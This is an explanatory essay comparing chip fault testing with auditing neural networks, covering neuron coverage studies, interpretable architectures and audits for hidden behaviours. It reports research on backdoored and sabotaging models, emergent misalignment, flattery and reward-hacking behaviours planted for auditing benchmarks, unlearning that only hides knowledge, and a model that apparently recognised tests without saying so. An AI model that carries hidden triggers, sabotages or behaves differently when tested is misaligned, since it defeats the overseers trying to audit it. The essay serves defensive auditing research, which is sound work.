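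Shenao Yan and colleagues similarly found in 2020 that coverage-guided search revealed fewer failures than gradient-guided search, and that retraining on the coverage-guided results improved robustness less. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Yang, Shi and colleagues repeated the experiments with a larger model, sharper images and more ways of generating tests, and confirmed that coverage was a worse guide than gradients.

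The replication also supports coverage in one respect, because retraining a model on images from the gradient search didn't repair the failures that the coverage search had found. The two searches can alter images in different ways, but the failures remained even when Yang and colleagues limited the coverage search to the kinds of change that gradients can make. A coverage search may therefore be worth running as a supplement, to find failures that adversarial training leaves in place.

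### Wrong answers from language models

Ren and colleagues ran the most thorough test on language models, comparing three transformer designs. In the main experiment, they took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two altered versions of the set, one with small changes that left the model's answer the same and one with small changes that made it wrong. For example, when a model had to decide whether two questions meant the same thing, misspelling "How" as "Htow" had no effect on its answer, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" changed it.

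If coverage reflects failures, adding the erroneous texts should raise it more than adding the harmless ones. Without this comparison, the results look impressive. Boundary coverage, which counts activations outside the training range, rose from 45% to between 62% and 68% for Llama-2 when the researchers added erroneous texts. But harmless texts had nearly the same effect. The figures below are averages for decoder-only models, which write text one token at a time, as Llama-2 does:

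| Measure | Rise with harmless texts | Rise with erroneous texts |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, t = 0.75 | 1.9 points | 4.1 points |
| k-multisection coverage, k = 100 | 3.8 points | 4.2 points |
| Boundary coverage | 21.6 points | 22.1 points |
| Strong-activation coverage | 21.8 points | 22.6 points |
| Causality-aware coverage | 0.1 points | 0.6 points |

According to the abstract, erroneous texts added an average of only 0.32 percentage points more coverage than harmless ones across all the measures and designs. The running text gives 0.28, and the printed results average about 0.23, but the difference is tiny in every case.

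Repeated sampling showed a statistically significant difference in all three designs for several measures, including strong-activation coverage and causality-aware coverage, which counts the connections between neurons that the tests reveal. But a tester who saw boundary coverage rise by 22 points couldn't tell whether the new texts had exposed thousands of errors or none.

Ren and colleagues also used coverage to guide a search for errors. Their program began with 1,000 texts and altered them by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses or repeating words. Whenever an altered text raised coverage, the program kept it and altered it again. They counted how many of 10,000 new texts caused errors in classification:

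| Guide for the search | Texts that caused errors |
|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Strong-activation coverage | 1,801 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| All three | 2,045 |

The abstract gives the gain from guidance as 4.56%, but the introduction gives it as 3.35%. The table supports the abstract's figure, since random changes produced errors in 15.89% of the texts and the combined search did so in 20.45%. That is 29% more errors, so the gain is more useful than it sounds. Neuron coverage alone added 15 errors, which is well within chance variation.

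On translation and summarisation, random changes lowered the BLEU score by 7.11%, while the combined search lowered it by 10.65%. BLEU measures how closely a model's output matches a reference text.

It is unclear whether guidance is worth the time it takes. At the random search's success rate, a tester would need about 12,900 texts to find 2,045 errors, so guidance saves about 2,900 texts. The combined search took about four and a half minutes for classification and over two hours for translation and summarisation, but the study does not include a time for the random search. A random search that ran for as long might have found as many errors.

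The results were similar for models with 110 million to 7 billion weights. But Llama-2, the newest of them, dates from 2023, and the largest current models are far bigger. The errors also came from small edits to short texts, so the study doesn't show how coverage relates to other failures, such as harmful advice or behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger.

### Coverage as a measure of variety

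Supporters of coverage can argue that it measures how varied a test set is and shouldn't be judged by whether it finds errors. Variety matters because 5,000 versions of the same question would leave most of a model's behaviour untested, no matter how many errors they caused.

Ren and colleagues found good evidence for this. They compared the 5,000 original texts with two sets built from a small sample of those texts and many slightly altered copies. One set was as large as the original and the other was larger. They expected the original set to have the highest coverage, then the larger set of copies, then the smaller. This order held in 26 of 33 combinations of measure and model for classification, and in 18 of 22 for translation and summarisation.

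They also checked whether coverage reflects the balance of categories. They expected coverage to be lowest for 2,500 texts from one category, higher for 5,000 texts from the same category, and highest for 5,000 texts split between two categories. This order held in 30 of 33 combinations.

The first of those rises is weak evidence, because most coverage measures tend to rise as a test set grows. Comparing the two sets of 5,000 is fairer because they are the same size. The set with two categories had higher coverage in 31 of 33 combinations and tied in the other two, where neuron coverage was already close to 100%. For Llama-2, boundary coverage was 32.7% with one category and 45.0% with two.

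NLC, which measures how widely the tests spread a layer's activations, accounts for several of the exceptions in the first experiment because it sometimes scored the larger set of copies below the smaller one. That is arguably a strength, since thousands of extra near-copies add little variety. But neither NLC nor its variant NLC+ separated erroneous texts from harmless ones in any of the three designs, so they are no better at finding failures.

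There is stronger evidence that causality-aware coverage is an improvement. It gave the expected order in all eight variety and balance tests, but so did boundary and strong-activation coverage. It also separated erroneous from harmless texts in every design, though the gaps were at most half a percentage point.

Surprise coverage measures how much of a range of surprise values the tests reach, where surprise is how far a test's activations are from those that the training data produced. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, one version had a moderate to extremely strong correlation with the share of adversarial inputs for five of the nine combinations of model and dataset. On a small digit classifier, the correlation was above 0.9 for every attack. But the tester has to choose an upper limit for the range, and lowering it to exclude the most surprising tenth of inputs reduced that correlation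 to between 0.08 and −0.23. Nobody has published a rule for setting the limit, so a tester can't know in advance which result to expect.

An auditor can reasonably use coverage to compare test sets or to choose which texts people should label first. Coverage can also show that a test set is too narrow, though for known categories, counting the texts in each one is simpler.

### Why coverage works better for chips

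Stuck-at faults are an imperfect model of physical damage, as bridging faults show. But every fault on the fault list is a departure from the chip's design, and manufacturers can use returned chips to find defects the list misses.

A neuron that stays inactive during testing may detect a language that the test set doesn't include, or it may have no use at all, so inactivity alone is not a fault. But the neuron could also respond to a secret trigger, which makes low coverage a reason to look further. Activating a neuron, however, doesn't show that it behaves properly.

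A network can also fail without activating any untested neurons. Suppose a network has one neuron, h = max(0, x₁ − x₂), and gives a positive label if h is above 0.5. The input (2, 1.4) gives h = 0.6 and a positive label. Changing the input slightly to (2, 1.6) gives h = 0.4 and a negative label. If the correct label is positive both times, the second answer is a failure, but it doesn't increase neuron coverage because the first input already activated the neuron. Small edits can fool a larger network in the same way, by shifting many activations slightly without activating any new neurons.

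Repairing a neural network is also less predictable than repairing software. A programmer who finds a bug can correct the faulty line and leave the rest alone. Dong and colleagues suggest that retraining a network on failed tests may instead produce effectively a new model, with no guarantee that it is more robust. Better tests therefore improve a network less directly than they improve software.

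The Williams–Brown formula does not apply to flaws that come from training, because every copy of the network has the same flaws and there is no yield to put into it. It could apply to copies that faulty hardware has damaged. If one copy in a thousand is damaged, the yield Y is 0.999, and tests with a fault coverage T of 95% would leave about 50 damaged copies per million undetected. That estimate holds only if T is the share of realistic faults that the tests detect, including damage to several parts at once.

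## Designing networks to be easier to test

Chip tests reach high fault coverage partly because designers add circuitry that lets testers set and read signals inside the chip, a practice known as design for testability. Neural network auditors need less help accessing internal signals than chip testers do, but more help determining what each part should do.

### A scan test step by step

Much of the difficulty in testing a chip comes from its flip-flops, which store one bit each. Their contents depend on what the chip has done since it started, so reaching a particular state can take a long sequence of inputs. Krste's watchdog circuit, for example, needs a full day of inputs.

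In a scan design, each flip-flop has a switch that selects one of two modes. In normal mode, the flip-flop stores the bit that the surrounding logic sends it. In scan mode, it stores the bit from the flip-flop before it, so the flip-flops form a chain from an input pin to an output pin.

Suppose flip-flops A, B and C hold the inputs of the earlier circuit y = (a AND b) OR c, and a fourth flip-flop, Y, stores the result. To check whether the AND gate's output is stuck at 0, the tester needs the pattern 110:

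| Clock pulse | Mode | Bit sent in | A | B | C | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scan | 0 | 0 | ? | ? | ? |
| 2 | Scan | 0 | 0 | 0 | ? | ? |
| 3 | Scan | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | ? |
| 4 | Scan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Normal | none | new value | new value | new value | 1 if sound, 0 if faulty |

The first four pulses shift the pattern in, and the fifth captures the circuit's output in Y. The tester then returns to scan mode and shifts the bits out while the next pattern shifts in. An ATPG program can treat the circuit as if it had no memory and never has to search for a sequence of inputs.

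The switches take up space on the chip and slow its signals slightly, so some designers leave certain flip-flops out of the chain. Shifting also takes time. With 100,000 flip-flops in a single chain, 1,000 patterns need about 100 million clock pulses, or two seconds at 50 million pulses a second. Splitting the flip-flops into 100 parallel chains reduces that to about 0.02 seconds.

### Test points, self-test and boundary scan

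A test point is an extra connection to a signal that is hard to set or observe. In the earlier circuit y = a OR (a AND b), four of the twelve stuck-at faults had no test. If the designer connects the AND gate's output to an extra pin, a tester can detect all twelve. But those four faults never affect y, so the maker may reject chips that would have worked.

Built-in self-test puts the tester on the chip. One circuit generates a fixed series of random-looking patterns, and another compresses the responses into a short number called a signature. The chip compares this with the signature of a fault-free circuit. A faulty chip's 16-bit signature matches by chance about once in 65,536 cases. The chip can repeat the test throughout its life without outside equipment, but the circuitry takes up space, and random patterns miss some faults. For example, a pattern can reveal that the output of a 20-input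 AND gate is stuck at 0 only if it sets every input to 1, which about one random pattern in a million does.

A self-test on a neuromorphic chip can check the network directly. In the earlier research, about ten nearly tied samples detected almost all critical faults, so a chip could store such samples with their correct answers and run them whenever it is idle. Ten black-and-white images of 28 × 28 pixels, at one byte per pixel, would fit in less than 8 kilobytes. If the neurons are analog circuits, though, their pulses vary slightly even on sound chips, so a test that required an exact signature would reject some sound chips. The self-test would have to compare the final labels or allow a margin around the expected pulse counts.

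Boundary scan, which became an industry standard in 1990, tests the connections between chips. Each pin gets a small storage cell. To check a wire on a circuit board, a tester loads a 1 into the cell at one end and reads the cell at the other.

### Access to a network's activations

An auditor who can run a network's weights on a trusted computer already has the equivalent of a complete scan chain. The auditor can stop the network after any layer, record or replace any activation, and continue. For Llama-3.1-8B, recording every MLP neuron takes less than a megabyte per token at two bytes per activation. The auditor can also replace the whole residual stream between two blocks to test the later block separately, much as boundary scan isolates a chip from its neighbours.

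An auditor with access to a network's activations can detect an error without having to propagate it to the output. For example, losing any one of the six neurons for the word after "an" barely changes the model's predictions, but an auditor who compares the activations with those of a good copy would see that the neuron outputs 0 only in the faulty copy.

A customer who can only send prompts to a model and read its answers has none of this access.

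Even with full access, an auditor can't tell which activation is correct without a good copy to compare with. To make networks testable without one, designers need to give them parts with separate functions that people can describe. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes a comparison with chips, pointing out that people who try to reverse-engineer networks are also "the hardware designers" and can choose structures that are easier to understand.

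### SoLU and the features it may hide

Elhage and colleagues changed the function that MLP neurons apply to their weighted sums. Their replacement, the softmax linear unit or SoLU, is

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

where x is the list of sums for a whole layer. Softmax turns the list into positive shares that add up to 1, so a neuron with a large sum suppresses the others. In a layer of eight neurons, suppose one has a sum of 4 and the rest have 0. SoLU gives the first neuron an activation of about 3.5. If the same total is spread over four neurons with sums of 1, each gets only about 0.18. Training therefore has a reason to represent a feature with one neuron instead of several.

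To measure the benefit, some of the paper's authors examined 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary one at each of five sizes. They spent a minute or two on each neuron without knowing which model it came from, and counted it as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the interpretable share was about 35% in the ordinary models and 60% in the SoLU models. In the largest, with 64 layers and 50 billion weights, the shares were 33% and 42%, a difference of about five neurons, which could easily be chance.

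SoLU alone made models perform like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues removed this penalty by adding a LayerNorm step, which subtracts the layer's average activation and divides by the spread. The resulting models performed like ordinary ones 0.95 to 1.05 times their size, and training slowed by less than 1%.

LayerNorm can undo the suppression. In the example with four neurons at 0.18 and four at 0, it turns the activations into 1 and −1, the same result it would give if SoLU had left the four active neurons at 1. A feature spread over several neurons can therefore still reach later layers at full strength, even though its activations look negligible before LayerNorm.

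Elhage and colleagues suspected that their SoLU models hid some features. They sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", and found many more unrelated examples among the weak activations after LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and covered only one neuron, but it suggests that SoLU may make some features easier to see and others harder, which is a poor tradeoff for an auditor who needs to find them all.

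### Allowing only a few neurons to be active

A stricter design sets weak activations to exactly zero, so that they cannot carry information an audit might miss. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a small language model on children's stories. Each of the model's MLP layers has 8,192 neurons, and only the eight most active for each token keep their activations.

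A language model described each of 100 random neurons from the network with a limit on active neurons, then used the description to distinguish passages that activate the neuron from passages that don't. It was right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons from an ordinary network with the same loss and 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 66.7% for an ordinary network of the same width, so the improvement comes mainly from the limit and not from having more neurons.

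The cost is width, since the sparse model's MLP layers are eight times wider than those of the ordinary model with the same loss. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 versions and found that the loss roughly follows

loss = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

where M is the layer's width relative to the residual stream and K is the number of active neurons. By this formula, going from 64 active neurons to eight requires layers about 2.3 times wider to keep the loss the same.

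For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the network still gave "eat" 95% of its original probability when the researchers switched off all but 11 neurons. Switching off only those 11 left "eat" with about 20% of its original probability, so some of the other neurons act as partial backups.

A model can have wider layers without using more computation if it skips the inactive neurons. In *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, Schug (2026) uses a small network to pick eight neurons at a time from a very large pool. In the largest models, each token uses less than 0.1% of the weights in these layers. With the same training computation, models of up to 4 billion weights predicted text about as well as standard designs or better. Schug examined what the neurons do in only one model, a four-layer model of children's stories, where similar groups of neurons handled related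 words, such as different names.

Mixture-of-experts models, already in wide use, may provide part of this benefit. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) reports that their neurons are significantly less polysemantic than those of dense models and proposes treating each expert as a single part. An auditor would then have far fewer parts to describe, although each would do more.

### Networks with mostly zero weights

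Limiting how many neurons are active still allows each one to have many connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that limits the connections. After each training step, the method keeps only the largest weights in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero, gradually tightening the limit. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

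Researchers trained sparse and ordinary models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, a pruning program searched for the smallest group of parts that could do it, with all other parts fixed at their average activations. The groups in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same loss.

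The group that handles quotation marks is small enough to describe completely. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive if the mark is double and negative if it is single. An attention head later finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The task uses nine of these components' 41 connections to the rest of the network.

In another task, the model must close a list with either one bracket or two. The researchers found that it detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the earlier tokens, and closes two brackets if the average is high enough. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. If this explanation is right, a long enough nested list should make the model wrongly close only one bracket, and it did. Long nested lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar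 ability.

This is the best evidence here that a more legible design helps with testing. The researchers had no good copy of the network, but they found an input that exposes a real error by understanding a few of the network's parts. A coverage score based on active neurons would not have identified that input, because short lists already activate the same parts.

A much larger share of individual weights can be explained in sparse models than in dense ones, but an auditor would still lack reliable descriptions for most nonzero weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* tests a description by removing a weight everywhere except where the description says it matters. Keeping the weight only in those places must recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and keeping it only in the other places must recover no more than 25%. On new text, descriptions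 reliably passed for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones.

The small groups themselves are also in doubt. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reproduces the main results of Gao and colleagues, then gives four lines of evidence that the pruning program finds groups that don't reflect how the full model works. A program that searches for any small group with a good score could find one that does the task differently from the intact network. Gao and colleagues found that removing the groups badly damages performance, which shows that the parts matter but not that the explanation is complete. They also acknowledge that fixing the other parts at their averages is an imperfect test.

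The amount of computation required is a more serious obstacle. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much, both to train and to run, as dense models of similar ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, reports that larger sparse models offer a better balance of ability and legibility, but keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still difficult.

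Gao and colleagues therefore also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. They suggest using this method on a narrow but important subject, such as deception. An auditor would then examine the sparse model in place of the dense one, and would have to test how closely the two match on that subject.

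### Confining a capability to chosen parts

In the designs above, training determines what each part does. A developer can instead choose in advance which part will learn a subject. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a general way to do this, in which the type of training text determines which parts of the network it can change.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used a version of this method to confine biology to chosen neurons and attention heads in a model with 254 million weights, trained on Wikipedia. Their procedure depends on how the training text is labelled:

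- On biology texts, training runs the whole network but updates only the chosen parts.
- On texts about other subjects, it sets the chosen parts to zero and updates the rest.
- On texts with uncertain labels, it runs and updates everything.

After training, the developer sets the chosen parts to zero to remove the biology knowledge. The method slowed the learning of general knowledge by 6%. The removal was also hard to reverse. Regaining the ordinary model's performance took 92 million tokens of further training on biology, compared with 13 million for a model whose biology knowledge was removed only after training.

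*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extends the idea to several capabilities at once. Its method, GRAM, adds small modules beside each MLP layer, one per subject. The subjects in a model with 800 million weights were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A virology text always updates the virology module but updates the rest of the network only half the time. The developer can switch each of the four modules on or off, so one training run gives 16 combinations.

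The main measure compares a model's loss on a subject with that of an ordinary model during training. A score of 0.6 means the model predicts texts on the subject as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. In a test on children's stories, subjects with active modules scored 0.95 on average, and general stories scored 0.94. Stories about deadlines scored 0.61 with their module off, compared with 0.65 for a model trained without those stories.

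These low scores are a success by the researchers' standard, because GRAM removed as much as leaving the stories out of training would have. But a score of 0.61 shows that a model can predict much of a subject from what it learned elsewhere, so an auditor can't treat a disabled module as proof that the model knows nothing about the module's subject.

GRAM is clearly better than ordinary data filtering when labels are incomplete. When only half the training data was labelled, subjects with inactive modules scored 0.60 under GRAM and 0.85 under filtering, which leaves the unlabelled texts in the training data. Roland and colleagues think that once a module specialises in a subject, unlabelled texts on that subject mostly change the same module. In experiments with models of up to 5 billion weights, removal became more effective as the models grew.

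For an audit, a module resembles a block in a chip design more closely than anything else in this section does, because the developer has specified what it should do. The auditor can switch it off and check that performance falls only on the module's subject. But this test covers only the capabilities that someone thought to name, and the rest of the network, which contains most of the weights, has no specification. Some capabilities may also overlap too much to separate, since the same knowledge can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon.

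### A vision model that became legible by accident

Networks can become easier to interpret without being designed for it. InceptionV1, the image model that provided early examples of polysemantic neurons, had almost no easily interpretable neurons in its last layer. In October 2026, Cammarata reported that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easily interpretable after architectural improvements that engineers had developed to help deep layers learn better. The model size and training data stayed the same.

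Cammarata also trained versions of the improved model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible at every size. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. If this holds, an auditor of a smaller network would get fewer and less specific descriptions, but the neurons would not represent arbitrary mixtures of concepts.

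The result is evidence against the assumption that a more legible network must perform worse, though it covers only one family of image models and comes from an informal essay. Researchers still disagree about whether neurons in language models are equally clear.

### When training works around the design

Unlike a chip defect, which doesn't change in response to a test, a network can change during training in response to a restriction. If the restriction raises the loss and a workaround exists, training will tend to find it, without any intention to deceive.

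In SoLU, the clearest example, the restriction hurt performance. Adding LayerNorm gave the network a way around the restriction and restored the lost performance, apparently along with some of the hidden features. Elhage and colleagues later added a warning to their paper that a neuron can have one clear meaning at its strongest activations and several at weaker ones, especially when designers optimise for clear strong activations. The test that Korznikov and colleagues used also gives more weight to strong activations, so a high score doesn't rule out other meanings at weaker ones.

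Exact zeros are harder to work around because a missing connection can't carry a signal. Even so, Gao and colleagues found that some concepts in their sparse models were spread over several parts that also did other work. Some parts also carried information, such as bracket depth, in the size of their activation, so describing only when they are active misses some of what they do.

The vision model is reassuring in this respect, because its legibility came with better learning and nothing in its training discouraged it. That could change if developers start selecting or training models for high interpretability scores. An auditor should therefore use at least one test that was not used to design or train the model. For example, if the designers optimised descriptions of strong activations, the auditor could test the descriptions on weak ones, or check what the neurons contribute to the output.

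Developers usually continue to train a language model after its main training, for instance to make it follow instructions, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether this would strengthen or erode the separation between modules. If the later training includes virology questions and updates the whole network, the shared parts could learn some of what only the virology module knew. The auditor should therefore repeat the test on the finished model, with each module switched off.

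## Auditing without a correct reference copy

Even if a network is easy to test, an auditor still needs to know which outputs are correct. A trained network has no design apart from its weights, so checking it against its design shows only that it computes what its weights specify.

Suppose the customer wanted y = (a OR b) AND c, but an engineer mistakenly drew the earlier circuit, y = (a AND b) OR c. The patterns 110, 010, 100 and 001 still detect all ten stuck-at faults, and every well-made chip passes, because the expected outputs come from the engineer's drawing. A tester who had the customer's request would notice the mistake on 110 and 001, where the output should be 0 but the circuit gives 1.

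Engineers track two kinds of coverage to catch such mistakes in design verification. Code coverage is the share of the design's description that the tests have run, and functional coverage is the share of the features and cases in the written specification that the tests have checked. A specification can leave cases out, but for a simple unit such as a 4-bit adder, it gives the right answer for all 256 pairs of inputs.

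Nobody has a complete specification for a language model. Developers train networks largely because they can't write down rules for tasks like recognising a face or summarising an article. The training data gives answers for only some inputs, a few of those answers are wrong, and the data doesn't specify what any neuron should do. An auditor could therefore activate every neuron, trace its effect to the output, and still not know whether the output is correct. The available substitutes for a specification are all partial.

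### Other models as references

Developers usually make a finished model by fine-tuning a base model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. The base model is a convenient reference because each neuron in the finished model has a counterpart in the same position, often with a similar role. The auditor can focus on the neurons that changed.

This comparison can't reveal a flaw that the base model already had or separate harmful changes from intended ones. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, gives the example of "abliterated" models, from which someone has removed the tendency to refuse requests. More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have the word in their names. All of them differ from their originals, so a difference alone doesn't show whether someone also added a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret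 trigger.

Auditors can compare learned features in the same way. OpenAI has done this for emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly elsewhere. In the original case, described in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2026), GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on insecure code. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* measured two million features on a small set of open-ended prompts, before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, ranked them by the change, and focused on the 1,000 that weakened most. As the title indicates, helpful-assistant features suppress the misalignment, so an auditor who looked only for new, suspicious activity could miss the cause.

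A separately trained model is a weaker reference. Its neurons have different roles because training started from different random weights, so the auditor can compare only outputs, as DeepXplore does. If two models disagree on a question with one right answer, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

A majority vote among several models helps if their errors are independent. If three models are each wrong on 5% of inputs, independently of each other, the vote is wrong on at most 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7% of inputs. But if all three share an error on 3% of inputs, the vote is wrong on at least 3%. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1986 with 27 programs that students had written separately from one specification. In one million tests, several programs failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict. Language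 models trained on much of the same web text probably share errors too.

### Relations between outputs

A tester who doesn't know the right answer may still know how two answers should be related. Metamorphic testing checks that relation, and it would have exposed the Pentium's division flaw without a second chip or the correct quotient. Dividing x by y and then multiplying by y should give x again. For x = 4,195,835 and y = 3,145,727, subtracting the result from x gives 0 on a sound processor but gave 256 on the flawed Pentium.

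For an image classifier, a tester can rotate a photograph by a few degrees and check that the label stays the same. For a language model, the tester can ask whether the Nile is longer than the Rhine and then whether the Rhine is shorter than the Nile. If the answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and the tester can tell this without looking up the rivers' lengths.

Comparing a model's answers to related inputs doesn't catch errors the model makes consistently. A model trained on a false date for a battle may give that date however the tester phrases the question. The expected relation between the answers can also be wrong for some inputs. For example, an image of a 6 shouldn't keep its label when turned upside down, because it becomes a 9. Removing a trigger word from a prompt would change a backdoored model's answer, but the tester would first have to include that word by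 chance.

### Written rules of behaviour

AI developers write rules for how their models should behave, such as rules against deceiving users or helping with cyberattacks. These rules are the closest thing to a chip specification, and an auditor could report functional coverage as the share of rules and listed situations that the tests have checked. But the rules don't specify what any neuron should do, and someone has to judge whether a model's answer breaks them.

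An audit against a clear rule can work without a correct reference copy. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic but did not train them to hide it. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three and didn't flag either of two benign models. These results are encouraging, but five correct out of five is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%, and a model trained to conceal its sabotage would be harder to catch.

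Rule-based testing also relies on a model behaving the same way in tests as in use. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training one model to put activations into words and another to reconstruct the activations from that description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes represented a situation as a test without mentioning this in its answer. Good behaviour in such a test is weaker evidence that the model will behave well in use.

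### Comparing each neuron with its base version

The most detailed evidence on using a base model as a reference comes from Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the base model, using both the text that activates it and the words that its output promotes. They applied this to models with three kinds of deliberately trained flaw:

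- backdoors
- emergent misalignment
- subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from training data that seems unrelated to them, such as lists of numbers

The researchers wanted to find the neurons behind each behaviour and then build an audit that could discover an unknown behaviour from the weights. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, they tested the audit on 68 LoRA adapters, which are small files that modify a model's weights. Sixty-three came from public sources, and the researchers trained the other five. Fifty-eight of the 68 added a hidden behaviour, such as believing a false fact, exploiting loopholes in a reward, or assuming the user's gender, and the other ten were clean.

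The auditor was Claude Opus 5.5, which received a folder for each model and no information about its training. It audited each of the 58 altered models three times with each of three sets of tools, for 174 audits per set:

| Tools | Correct audits |
|---|---|
| Model outputs only | 40% |
| Outputs and steering | 61% |
| Outputs, steering and neuron readings | 75% |

Steering here means pushing the model's activations further in the direction that fine-tuning changed most, which makes the trained behaviour more visible. Steering accounts for 21 of the 35 points gained over using outputs alone, and neuron readings account for the other 14.

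Neuron readings are most valuable when the tests never trigger the behaviour. One model discussed Israeli food only when the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared in the outputs, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it in all three attempts. Shone and Dunlap attribute this to fine-tuning reusing neurons whose roles were already set in the base model. A neuron for a familiar subject can therefore reveal what the new training was about.

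At 75%, one in four audits of altered models was still wrong, and the figure excludes any false accusations against the ten clean models. Another copy of Claude Opus 5.5 graded the answers against descriptions of the training that a real auditor wouldn't have. LoRA adapters are also an unusually easy case because the file contains only the change from the base model. If a developer releases only a finished model, an auditor has no base model to subtract from it.

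Neurons did less well at a related task, detecting harmful text. Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons they chose generally beat keyword and similarity searches but usually lost to classifiers trained on labelled examples. Unlike those classifiers, the neurons need no labels, which is an advantage when nobody knows what to label.

Comparing a model with an earlier version can also show whether it has lost a capability. Developers sometimes use "unlearning", further training meant to remove hazardous knowledge, and check the result with multiple-choice questions. On a set of 1,987 cybersecurity questions, some unlearned models scored close to 25%, the same as guessing. Shone and Dunlap instead compared the probabilities that the models gave to the full text of each answer. According to 新智元, 14 of 23 unlearned models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered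 correctly before unlearning. In several, returning a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some right answers rank first again. The low test scores therefore did not show that the models had lost the knowledge.

Anthropic's *AuditBench* (2026) reports less favourable results for looking inside models. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each trained to play a fictitious model with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret political loyalties. Each behaviour was trained in four ways. An AI agent then audited the models with 13 different sets of tools. The most effective sets relied only on the audited model's answers to varied prompts written by another model. Tools that examine the network's internals helped mainly with the easier targets. Some tools gave accurate evidence when tested alone but didn't improve the audit, because the agent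 used them too little or drew the wrong conclusion from them.

The two results are compatible. Varied prompts can reveal flattery, which appears in many conversations, but can easily miss a behaviour that appears only in 2027. The success of an audit therefore depends on the behaviours in the benchmark, just as fault coverage depends on the fault list.

### Hardware Trojans and network backdoors

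An attacker can choose a fault that ordinary tests will miss. A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip, with a trigger that activates under some condition and a payload that then does the harm. *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (Raptis, Kling and colleagues, 2025) lists payloads that leak information, change the chip's function or stop it from working.

Suppose a Trojan activates only when four internal signals each take a value that occurs on 10% of random patterns. If the signals are independent, one random pattern in 10,000 will activate it. If each value occurs on 1% of patterns, one in 100 million will. Tests with complete stuck-at coverage can easily miss the Trojan, because the fault list comes from the original netlist, which doesn't include the Trojan's wires.

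A network backdoor also waits for a rare condition, but it is hidden in a different way:

| | Hardware Trojan | Network backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Added or altered circuitry | Ordinary weights |
| Usual trigger | A rare internal state | A pattern in the input, such as a patch on an image |
| Usual origin | Tampering with the design or at the factory | Malicious examples in the training data |
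| On the list of parts? | Not if added after the design | Yes |
| Trusted reference | The original design, if that is clean | An earlier version, if that is clean |

A list of all the network's weights therefore includes the backdoor but doesn't identify it. The two cases are most alike when the attacker has compromised the reference itself. Raptis and colleagues consider a provider that inserts the Trojan during chip design, so the Trojan would pass a test against that design. Similarly, comparing a network with its base model won't reveal a backdoor that the base model learned in its original training.

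### Exciting every rare signal many times

In 2009 Rajat Subhra Chakraborty and colleagues published MERO, short for "multiple excitation of rare occurrence", a way of generating tests for Trojans at unknown locations. It exploits the attacker's need for a trigger that rarely occurs. The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Simulate the trusted design on many random patterns and list every signal that rarely takes one of its two values.
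2. Sort the patterns by how many of these rare values they produce.
3. Starting with the best, flip each pattern's input bits one at a time, and keep a flip if it produces more rare values.
4. Add the pattern to the test set if it excites a signal that still needs more tests. Stop when every listed signal has taken its rare value at least N times.

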